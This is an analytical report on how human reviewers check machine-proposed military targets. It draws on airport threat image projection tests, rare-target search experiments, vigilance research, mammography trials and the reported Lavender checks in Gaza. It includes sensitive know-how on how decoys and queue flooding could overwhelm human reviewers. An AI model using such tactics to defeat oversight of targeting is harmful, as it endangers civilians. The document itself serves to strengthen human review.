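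Even a unit's score takes too long to measure at the start of a war, so it would have to be measured in the months before. Before the strikes on Iran, American staff had days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Injecting tests at a rate of 2.9% would have produced about 29 tests. If reviewers had caught 23, the confidence interval for their catch rate would have run from about 65% to 94%, which is too wide to tell a fairly weak unit from a very good one.

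Checked luggage is a better model for such a programme than cabin baggage. Target reviewers are usually far from the scene, so supervisors can build a complete false nomination, with an image, a box, a label, a score and supporting reports, and check it before use. The supporting reports are the difficult part, because a reviewer who asks for fresh imagery of an invented vehicle will see an empty field and soon learn that asking for more intelligence exposes the tests. Supervisors would have to prepare answers to the likely requests, or count the request itself as a catch.

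Missed tests are also more dangerous in targeting. If a screener misses a projected gun, no real gun gets through, but if a reviewer approves a fake nomination, it enters a system for arranging strikes and must be removed before a commander or pilot acts on it. The airport system ends each test as soon as the screener responds or runs out of time. An army could do the same, but it would then learn nothing about what happens to an objection after a reviewer raises it, which is the stage where the 2019 remark about the Minab school was lost. Following the objection to the target list would measure more but require tighter control of the fake data.

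### Test images that are too easy

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from a European airport. They found visible flaws in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They considered the whole scene unrealistic in 26%, often because the weapon lay openly in a tray, where no smuggler would put it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software projected the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag, suitcase or backpack.

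TIP scores would mean very little if screeners were catching the flaws and not the weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* by showing the same images to 83 other screeners, with and without the projected weapon. Weapons at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find. But only about one image in six had this flaw, and they estimated that without it the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

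Simple bags distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out images of bags with little in them, the catch rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The software adds weapon images to bags at random, whereas a smuggler would pick a cluttered bag. This probably helps explain why, at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real items in covert tests.

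Injected nominations could have the same fault. If supervisors place false targets at random, many will end up where no competent enemy would put a decoy, and reviewers will reject them for that reason. Test designers should choose sites, weather and surrounding objects as an enemy would. Doing this well takes intelligence staff who know how the enemy hides and imitates equipment, and they are usually busy with other work.

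Schwaninger co-wrote the 2005 reliability study, both studies of realism and the 2025 analysis of covert tests. The two papers from 2025 also list him at CASRA, a security research centre in Zurich. Not all the findings favour TIP, which is reassuring, but much of the evidence for it comes from one research group and a few European airports.

### The missing false alarms

A reviewer who rejected every nomination would catch every injected test. Cabin TIP has no good protection against this because it can't measure false alarms properly. When a screener rejects a bag and the software has projected nothing, the screener may still be right, because the bag may contain a real knife. Buser and colleagues had only total counts of such rejections, and many were for oversized liquids or laptops that passengers had left in their bags.

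In the 2005 cabin study, some screeners never pressed the button on a bag without a projection, while one pressed it on 19% of such bags. In an earlier paper, Hofer and Schwaninger advised against using the hit rate alone for TIP and recommended measures that combine it with the false alarm rate.

The strict and lenient reviewers described earlier differ only in their threshold for objecting. A programme that counted only catches would still rate the strict reviewer four times as high, and would not record that this reviewer also blocked about 12% of the legitimate targets. If the scores affected careers, reviewers would have a reason to object more often, and commanders would soon complain about the delays.

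The checked-luggage system also shows screeners harmless bags. In the 2005 study, half of the test images contained no explosive, so researchers could calculate each screener's false alarm rate. To do the same for target review, supervisors would inject nominations they know to be correct and count how many the reviewer rejects. They would need twice as many injections to measure these wrong rejections as precisely as they measure caught errors. They would also need to be certain what each target was, and an entry in an official database isn't enough, since the American one listed the Minab school as a military building for years.

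### Known deceptions and new ones

The catch rate at the European airport may have risen because screeners got better at finding weapons or because they came to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of its TIP images each year, so most of the library could have stayed the same throughout the study. A screener who worked there for all four years at the average rate would have seen about 2,760 test images. Two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of each item, contain about 500 items, so the screener would have seen each item five or six times on average. Immediate feedback makes the items easier to remember.

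Familiarity with the library would matter less if enemies used the same items, but an adversary who adapts will look for something that isn't in it. In the covert tests, people who were good at finding projected guns and bombs tended to be good at finding real ones. The airport drew the smuggled items from the same categories as the projected ones, so the tests don't settle whether this skill carries over to items outside the library's categories. TIP data also can't show whether people who are good at rejecting last year's decoys will reject a new kind.

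The confidence interval can hide this problem. Suppose the 100 injected tests consist of ten copies each of ten deceptions, and reviewers always catch eight and never catch the other two. The score is 80%, and the formula gives an interval of 72% to 88%. But the unit has been tested on only ten different deceptions. If those ten were a random sample of what an enemy might try, the interval would run from about 55% to 100%. They aren't, because an enemy who discovers one of the two that always work will use it every time, and the catch rate will then be zero.

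A command should therefore report the catch rate for each type of deception and focus on the lowest. This takes many more tests. The ten-person unit would need about 69 working days, instead of a week, to get 100 for each of ten types. Bad results are more informative than good ones, because missing a well-known decoy reveals a problem the unit can fix, while catching them all shows only that the enemy will need a new one.

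Keeping a library current would take a permanent staff. For target review, the staff would have to collect reports and captured examples of enemy deceptions, reproduce the deceptions, and record them with the sensors that reviewers use. The library would always lag behind new deceptions, because somebody has to discover or imagine each one first.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest items when the average catch rate approaches 90%. The test can then tell reviewers apart again, but scores from different years become hard to compare, since a fall could mean worse reviewers or harder images. To track a trend, a command would have to keep some items unchanged and show them rarely enough that nobody learned them.

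New equipment can make a library obsolete all at once. Airports are adopting scanners that produce three-dimensional images, and in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, Wang, Megherbi and Breckon describe extending TIP to these scans as a significant challenge. In target review, the recognition software changes too, and an injected nomination is realistic only if the current software would have made that mistake. After each update, technicians would have to run the whole library through the software again, remove the deceptions that no longer fool it, and look for any that now do.

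## Rare-target experiments: whether test images make reviewers catch more

Injected tests can measure how many false nominations reviewers catch, but the airport studies of TIP scores don't show whether the tests also make reviewers catch more. The reason to expect an improvement is the prevalence effect, the rise in misses when the thing a person is searching for is rare. If rarity causes misses, adding known examples might prevent some of them.

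In psychologists' search experiments, the "target" is whatever the person is looking for. A reviewer of machine-proposed targets is looking for false nominations, not enemy vehicles, so one who has grown used to finding nothing wrong will tend to approve.

### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see and to report whether each contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his colleagues thought that after many pictures without a target, people stop searching too early.

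Another explanation is that people shift their threshold when targets are rare, requiring more evidence before they report one, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz supported this explanation over the idea that people become worse at telling targets from other objects.

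Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a simpler explanation, that people often notice the rare target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 pictures for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half could press another key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the share of tools missed.

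| Share of pictures with a tool | No correction key | Correction key, first answers | Correction key, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections reversed a miss. People without the key also slowed down just after missing a rare tool, which suggests that some of them knew they had made a mistake, although nobody had told them. In the final answers, the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a smaller one.

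An experiment that Wolfe's group published in 2007 points the other way. They penalised very fast answers, and the miss rate stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested in their own paper that people could have avoided the penalty by starting their search later. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, report that people still miss rare targets when they have to slow down and may correct themselves. Both sides may be right, because a correction key helps only with targets a person has noticed, and a good decoy, unlike a hammer among birds, isn't obvious even once seen.

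A correction key would still be easy to add to target review. The system could hold each approval for a few seconds so the reviewer could take it back. This would help with slips in fast work, but not with reviewers who no longer expect errors or who have stopped paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from June 2026, proposes that people disengage more often when they rarely find anything.

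### Cancers hidden in ordinary work

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained many of the cancers that radiologists miss. A radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, which makes hasty key presses unlikely. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity leads radiologists to miss cancers in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Each image went to one radiologist, who didn't know it was a test. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

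The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A shifted threshold explains only part of the fall in misses. On the bell-curve model used earlier for target reviewers, a shift that raised false alarms from 20% to 27% would have cut misses from 30% to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. The rest of the fall could reflect a more thorough search, another difference between clinic and laboratory, or chance, since the clinical figures come from single readings of 100 cases. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health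 is at stake.

The study measured how well radiologists detected cancer but did not improve their detection. The inserted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which Evans and her co-authors considered too small a change to affect how the radiologists worked. Airports insert TIP images almost as rarely, and at about that rate, Fleck and Mitroff's participants without a correction key still missed nearly a third of the tools.

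### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slowing responses and adding other, more frequent targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped: a short burst in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. The burst also increased false alarms.

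The method has since been tested on 125 newly trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers got full feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that bursts of this kind made people more willing to report a target, and that the change lasted into later blocks where targets were rare again. But searching simulated bags in an examination differs from screening at a working checkpoint, and the trial doesn't show whether the change lasts through weeks of ordinary work.

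If a burst only moves the threshold, the number of correct nominations blocked per extra catch depends on how far it moves. The lenient reviewer from the earlier example catches 2 of 10 false nominations and blocks about 2 of 990 correct ones. Under the same model, catching 5 means blocking about 23 correct ones, and catching 8 means blocking about 122. Each of the first three extra catches therefore comes with about 7 more blocked correct nominations, and each of the next three with about 33. A commander might accept a moderate shift and refuse a large one.

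Feedback can also make people flag too many images, as exaggerated reports of misses did in a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports a benefit from false feedback, but commands should avoid giving it, because reviewers who discovered that supervisors had invented mistakes would have good reason to ignore the next warning.

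### Tests spread through the work

A burst takes people away from their normal work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and three colleagues tried mixing the known targets into that work instead. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. Some students got a burst halfway through, and others got 50 extra trials with a T, scattered among 250 ordinary ones. After each extra trial, a red circle showed where the T was. Both methods raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

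The lack of false alarms is less encouraging than it seems, because anyone who looks carefully can tell an L from a T. The tests were also frequent. One trial in six was a test, and these scattered tests raised the overall share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. If 1% of nominations are false, supervisors would have to add about five tests to every 50 ordinary nominations just to raise the apparent share of false ones to 10%.

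In the next experiment, which matters more for deception, people searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the tests. When every test contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. This is consistent with data from a mobile game about airport screening, in which players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of the rarest items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. How often people encounter each kind of target seems to matter more than how often they find any target.

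Eye tracking suggested why. After many tests with one letter, people looked first at shapes that resembled it. They did not look at the target in 12.5% of trials that contained one, compared with 17.8% without tests. But once they had looked at it, they were not significantly better at recognising it.

That makes the result harder to apply to target review. The software has already drawn a box around the object, so the reviewer usually looks in the right place and has to judge what is there. Such tests may help most when the evidence of an error lies outside the box, as the school's painted walls and sports field might have at Minab. They would help less with a convincing decoy in the middle of the frame.

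Tasks in which people judge a single item are closer to target review. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. Their explanation is that a long run of confirmed correct answers teaches people how rare the exceptions are. Target reviewers seldom get prompt confirmation, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people searching for letters. This also suggests that supervisors should give feedback on tests but not congratulate reviewers on each ordinary approval.

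Field evidence that test images improve detection is limited. Becker and his co-authors cite research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case. This result leaves open whether test cases help a person who works alone.

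For deceptions nobody has seen before, it may work better to teach reviewers what is normal. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned 14 categories of harmless items and could then search simulated bags effectively for whatever didn't belong. A target reviewer could likewise study how real missile launchers are parked, supplied and guarded, and object when a nomination doesn't fit. A careful enemy can copy those details, but each one makes the decoy more expensive.

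### Letting reviewers see the machine fail

Training could also include errors by the recognition software itself. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system fail to raise alarms, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen the failures checked the alarms more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully and followed wrong advice just as often.

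Approving a false nomination means following wrong advice, so this training improved the less relevant behaviour. Trainees had seen the alarm fail but had not seen a wrong diagnosis, so they may have learned to distrust only the alarm. If so, target reviewers need to see several kinds of confident but wrong nominations during training, though the experiment didn't test this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Failure training is still worth trying because it is cheap and involves no live operations, but a command should measure the catch rate afterwards instead of assuming that it has risen.

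### Keeping a false nomination away from weapons

The hospital study shows how to hide a test in live work. Evans and her co-authors gave each test case a fictitious name, birth date and identification numbers, attached a suitable history, and blocked it from any official interpretation. No patient was harmed, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

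In target review, an injected nomination might show a civilian lorry labelled "missile launcher" with a high score. If the reviewer approves it, the test must end on that reviewer's screen, before the file reaches anyone who plans strikes.

Tagging a file as a test is a weak barrier, because the file looks real if the tag is lost. Strike-planning software would be safer if it accepted only nominations with an identifier issued by the live sensor system, and test files never received one. A technical fault would then lead to a rejected file rather than a strike. The coordinates could also exist only in the on-screen picture, so that the file contains no position a weapon could use.

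Software can't stop a reviewer from phoning an aircrew about a test nomination or mentioning it to the next shift, so someone on duty has to know which files are tests and have the authority to halt any action that results from them. Technicians must also keep test files out of permanent records. A forgotten test could stay in the official database for years, as the outdated label on the Minab school did.

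The results also need protection, since a list of decoys that reviewers missed would be very useful to an enemy. Becker and his co-authors note that TIP performance data are already classified.

### When to tell reviewers, and what they learn to expect

Reviewers should learn as soon as they respond that a nomination was a test. This removes the false file quickly and probably also helps them detect targets. In the final letter experiment, tests without feedback improved detection only for the letter that appeared in most of them. With feedback, detection of the less frequent letter also improved slightly.

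Reviewers can know that they are being tested, but they must not be able to tell which nominations are tests until they have answered. The students could tell from the red circles that they were being tested, and they still improved. Concealing individual tests gets harder as they become more frequent. When radiologists were each shown about seven inserted cases over nine months, none reported recognising one, but Evans and her co-authors thought that clinicians would notice at once if even 10% of cases had cancer. A low rate is easy to conceal but may not improve anyone's performance, and raising it enough to help may give reviewers more chances to learn what the tests look like.

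Telling reviewers that the target rate is high is not a substitute for showing them more test images. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) cites evidence that expectations based on experience affect a search differently from expectations based on instructions.

High scores mean little if reviewers have learned to recognise the tests. A command can check for this by asking staff who didn't build the tests to pick them out from a mix of test and ordinary nominations. If they do much better than chance, the tests have some feature that gives them away.

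Reviewers may also come to assume that every oddity is a test. They should object to a suspicious nomination whether or not it is a test, so the assumption does no harm until the reviewer or a supervisor treats the objection as part of an exercise and nobody investigates. The system should therefore show immediately when an objection did not concern a test, and a named officer should then have to resolve it.

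A worse habit would be to approve doubtful nominations in the belief that the system will stop any false ones, when it stops only those that supervisors planted. Reviewers need to understand that when no message follows an approval, the nomination was not a test, and that the lack of a message is not evidence that the target is real.

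## Limits on continuous image inspection

Airports also limit how long a screener may look at images continuously, on the theory that people miss more as time passes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stay away from images for at least ten minutes. The requirement applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners can spend the ten minutes on another job, such as searching bags by hand.

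An army could easily copy this rule for target review, but little research supports the choice of 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit does not come from studies of X-ray images. They think it probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, based on a conversation with an airport security expert.

### The clock test

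That research describes a vigilance decrement, in which people detect less or respond more slowly as a monitoring task goes on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces its history to radar. A Royal Air Force report from 1944 found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45, though it didn't give the number of operators. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a hand move around a clock face for two hours and report the occasional jump of two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant vigilance.

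Psychologists have two main explanations for why detection declines during continuous monitoring. In resource theory, monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention, so detection should fall fastest when there is a lot to process. In underload theory, monotony lets the mind wander, so detection should fall fastest when little happens. An army would slow the flow of nominations if it accepted resource theory, but keep its reviewers busy if it accepted underload theory.

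Inspecting an image also differs from watching a clock. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, a presentation from the US Sandia National Laboratories, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out that the signals in vigilance experiments typically last milliseconds. An observer who looks away misses the signal for good. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves the belt, so a short lapse needn't cause an error. The presentation describes a study in which 187 American officers, who normally worked 30 minutes at a time, screened bags for two hours without a break, but it gives no results.

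A reviewer with a still image and a file is much like the baggage screener. One watching live drone video is more like Mackworth's observers, because a vehicle may cross the picture only once.

### Baggage screening for up to an hour

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the European rule by having 71 professional screeners inspect simulated cabin baggage for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Each screener did the test twice, once with a threat in one bag out of eight and once with a threat in half the bags. Detection did not decline over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect it, although screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

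Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that screeners in the experiment became less willing to report a threat when threats were rarer and more willing when they were common. Tiredness alone would not explain shifts in opposite directions, so the screeners were probably learning how often threats appeared, which is the prevalence effect. Their threshold for reporting threats had settled after the first 20 minutes, so a 20-minute limit would have come too late to prevent the change.

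Laboratory conditions are more favorable than those at a real checkpoint, though. Even the lower rate, one threat in eight bags, is far above the rate at any real checkpoint, and a missed threat in the laboratory doesn't kill anyone.

*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used threat image projection data from working airports to analyse screening sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that the share of threats caught stayed level when screeners worked slowly, but that when they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser's thesis mentions only a drop of two percentage points, which matches the 20-minute figure but not the 30-minute one.

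In an 18-week field study at one international airport, Buser and colleagues asked 22 screeners in a remote room to work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. The two groups inspected 436,512 images and had average catch rates of 85.5% and 85.7%. In the long-session group, time into the session made no significant difference to the catch rate at low or average workloads, but at high workloads the rate fell as the session went on. The published coefficients imply that, at a workload one standard deviation above the mean, the catch rate fell from about 87% at one standard deviation before the average time into a session to 81% at one standard deviation after it.

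This counts against underload theory, which predicts the steepest fall in performance when there is little to do. Resource theory fits better, but it doesn't explain why the screeners also got faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. Buser and colleagues prefer dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people protect their attention by speeding up and answering "no threat" more readily.

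They suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes, which fits their survey of screeners. On average, respondents called 32 minutes the best length and said work became difficult after 39. But the study is weaker evidence for a full hour than its 60-minute limit suggests. The average long session lasted only 34.7 minutes, and screeners could stop when they felt tired, so those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt able to continue.

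The workload finding is harder to interpret because Buser and colleagues measured load as the number of images a screener finished per minute, so a screener who rushes creates a high load. The figures don't establish how much of the fall came from a heavy flow of bags and how much from rushing. An army also can't adopt 5.4 images a minute as a danger threshold. The published averages work out at about seven images a minute for the long-session group, so a pace that counted as fast at one airport would have been slower than average at the other.

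Differences between screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in whether a test image was caught, while time, load, time of day and date together accounted for under 2%. A command might therefore gain more by retraining its weakest reviewers than by shortening everyone's sessions, although it would need months of test results to identify those reviewers.

### More than a million mammograms

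Breast screening provides a much larger test. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will both be least attentive to the women at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the second reader go through the batch in the opposite order (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

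The trial of 1,194,147 women found no benefit from opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which is above the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.02 to 0.04). Opposite orders should also have produced more disagreements, because an alert reader would catch what a tired one had missed, but the disagreement rates were 3.43% with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order.

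The result shows that reversing the order doesn't help in short batches. Half the batches had 35 women or fewer, and reading 35 cases takes about 40 minutes at the average speed. To study longer sessions, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Most of them read for over two hours. Cancer detection did not fall significantly. The share of women recalled for more tests dropped from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because readers raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

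The finding on cancers is less conclusive than one would expect from such a large study. The published odds ratio is 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, or 40 such steps, the best estimate is an 8% relative fall in the odds of detecting a cancer (0.998<sup>40</sup> is about 0.92), with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

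A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a 5% relative fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat this study as partly contrary, but the English estimate for 100 cases is similar, at about 4%, so the two studies may differ mostly in statistical significance. As in England, false alarms in Norway fell much more than detections did, by 19%.

Both patterns are consistent with a rising threshold for objecting. Whether that does harm depends on how clearly errors stand out. In the bell-curve model of target review, the strict reviewer from the earlier example catches 80% of false nominations and blocks about 12% of correct ones. If the threshold rises until this reviewer blocks 30% fewer correct nominations, roughly the fall in English recalls, the catch rate falls from 80% to 74%. Now suppose an enemy makes decoys good enough to halve the distance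 between the two curves. The same change in threshold then lowers the catch rate from 44% to 36%. The reviewer loses about a thirteenth of the catches in the first case and nearly a fifth in the second, for the same saving in work.

Breaks partly reset the readers' threshold for recall. The English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, fewer as the session went on, and more again after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues see this as a reason to interrupt readers less, because the extra recalls were mostly unnecessary. A command worried about deception might reasonably want more breaks, since some of the additional objections would be to convincing decoys.

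The readers also chose their own pace and decided when to stop, advantages that target reviewers often lack. The trial's findings apply only to programmes in which two people read each case, according to *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research.

Work on surveillance footage is closer to the military task. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* tested whether experienced and inexperienced operators noticed an unexpected event in plain view. They were not more likely to miss it in longer footage, and experience did not help them notice it. But the extra footage was monotonous, so viewers may have relaxed during it and looked up when something happened. The report of the 2016 mammogram trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues lists operating military drones among the laboratory tasks that have shown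 a decrement. None of the studies described here tested people who approve machine-proposed targets.

### Breaks, rates and shifts

A workload cap can limit the minutes a reviewer works without a break, the number of items per hour, or the total length of a shift. These limits are easy to confuse. The subtitle of Meuter and Lacherez's paper refers to "shift length", but the paper covers sessions of no more than half an hour. A cap on one quantity can also barely limit the others. Under the 20-minute rule, a screener who inspects seven images a minute could still see 2,240 in an eight-hour day.

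Researchers have most directly studied limits on how long a reviewer works without a break, and the results don't support 20 minutes as a threshold at ordinary workloads. The number of extra staff such a limit requires depends on whether reviewers have other useful work during breaks. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) explains that rotation is harder to arrange in remote screening than at a checkpoint. If reviewers are idle during breaks, ten screens that somebody must watch continuously need the following staffing.

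| Work and break | Reviewers needed for ten screens | Changes of reviewer at each screen in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, then 10 | 15 | 36 |
| 40 minutes, then 10 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 60 minutes, then 10 | 11.7 | 12 |

Changing reviewers is a bigger problem in target review than in airport screening. In the 2023 field study, screeners took less than four seconds per image on average, so they had almost nothing to hand over. A nomination may stay open for hours while a reviewer waits for new imagery, and whoever takes it over also receives the first reviewer's opinion. Reviewers would do better to keep their own open cases through a break and hand them over only at the end of a shift.

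The evidence for a cap on items per hour is indirect but more encouraging, because catch rates fell over time mainly when people worked fast. Neither airport study imposed a cap, so neither shows how many misses a cap would prevent. At the airport in the 2023 study, only 15% of images fell in the high-load range, and Buser and colleagues expected only a small overall gain from avoiding that range. Halving the permitted rate would also double the number of reviewers needed for the same flow. An hourly cap limits only the average pace, so a reviewer can meet it by spending a long time on two nominations and a few seconds on each of the rest. Whether to set a minimum time for each item is therefore a separate question.

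Limiting total shift length has the least support in this research. A 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, described in both Buser's thesis and the field study, compared screeners' performance across four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, but the ability to tell threats from harmless items did not. A four-hour laboratory study is weak evidence about performance in the eleventh hour of a wartime night shift. A command may still have good reasons to limit shifts, such as protecting reviewers' sleep and health. Replacing two 12-hour shifts with three eight-hour shifts requires 50% more reviewers but adds only one handover a day.

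### Flooding the reviewers

An enemy can exploit any of these limits. One way is flooding, which means making the software nominate more targets than people can review properly. Cheap decoys can do this even if most of them fool nobody, because a reviewer still has to look at each one before rejecting it.

Suppose ten reviewers may each handle 50 nominations a day, or 500 in total, and the software normally produces 400. If an enemy causes 300 more a day, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After three days, 600 nominations are waiting, which is more than a full day's work. If the commander lifts the cap instead, each reviewer must handle 70 a day and has 29% less time for each. Those are the conditions in which the airport screeners missed more. Buser and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied more on automation under high workloads. The extra nominations could therefore make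 reviewers more willing to accept the software's label when the enemy has made it less reliable.

A break rule modelled on the European one would make the shortage worse. In quiet periods images arrive with gaps, so the rule doesn't apply and all ten reviewers are available. When images arrive without gaps, each reviewer may work only 20 minutes in every 30, and the unit loses a third of its capacity when it needs it most. The word "normally" in the European rule allows airports some exceptions, and a commander under attack would probably use the same wording to make them.

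The cap protects civilians only if an unreviewed nomination can never become an approved one. Even then, the enemy can benefit from flooding the queue, because real targets may move away while they wait for review. Commanders will notice that loss quickly, and the reported decision to bypass the alerts before the Minab strike suggests they may bypass this safeguard too. Deciding whether to accept the delay or call in more reviewers is easier before a war than during one. In this example, the reserve would need four more people, who would be idle or on other work most of the time.

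Sorting the queue could reduce the delay, but ranking by the software's confidence would put the most convincing decoys first. A sudden rise in similar nominations is a reason to suspect deception, so a supervisor could have one person examine the whole group for signs of a common cause. The reviewer should be able to reject or suspend the group in one step, but not approve it, since one mistaken approval would release every false target in it.

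A flood of decoys may also change what reviewers look for. If hundreds of crude decoys arrive, false nominations are no longer rare, and reviewers should become more willing to object. But the letter-search experiments suggest that a day spent rejecting crude decoys may not make reviewers any better at spotting a few convincing ones.

Injected tests could show whether a unit's catch rate holds up under such pressure, but not quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to 87%, the size that Meuter and Lacherez found, the unit would need about 270 tests at the normal pace and another 270 at the faster one. At 700 nominations a day, with one test in every 34, the second set alone would take about 13 days. A surge could be over by then, so a command would have to rehearse surges in advance to learn its reviewers' limits.

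## Minimum review time: the reported twenty-second checks in Gaza

When nominations pile up, reviewers can keep pace by spending less time on each one. A minimum review time would prevent this. The best-known report of very short checks concerns the war in Gaza. Israeli officers described approving strikes there on people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants.

### What the officers described

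*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. An officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Common Dreams quotes an officer, B., who told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". Yet the officers knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

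The 20-second figure is one officer's description of a personal habit, not a measured average. Even if it is typical, what the officer checked matters more than how long the check took. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the software has marked a woman. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong, and every man among them would have passed this check however long it took.

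### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In an April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions. The procedures also require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians for each strike.

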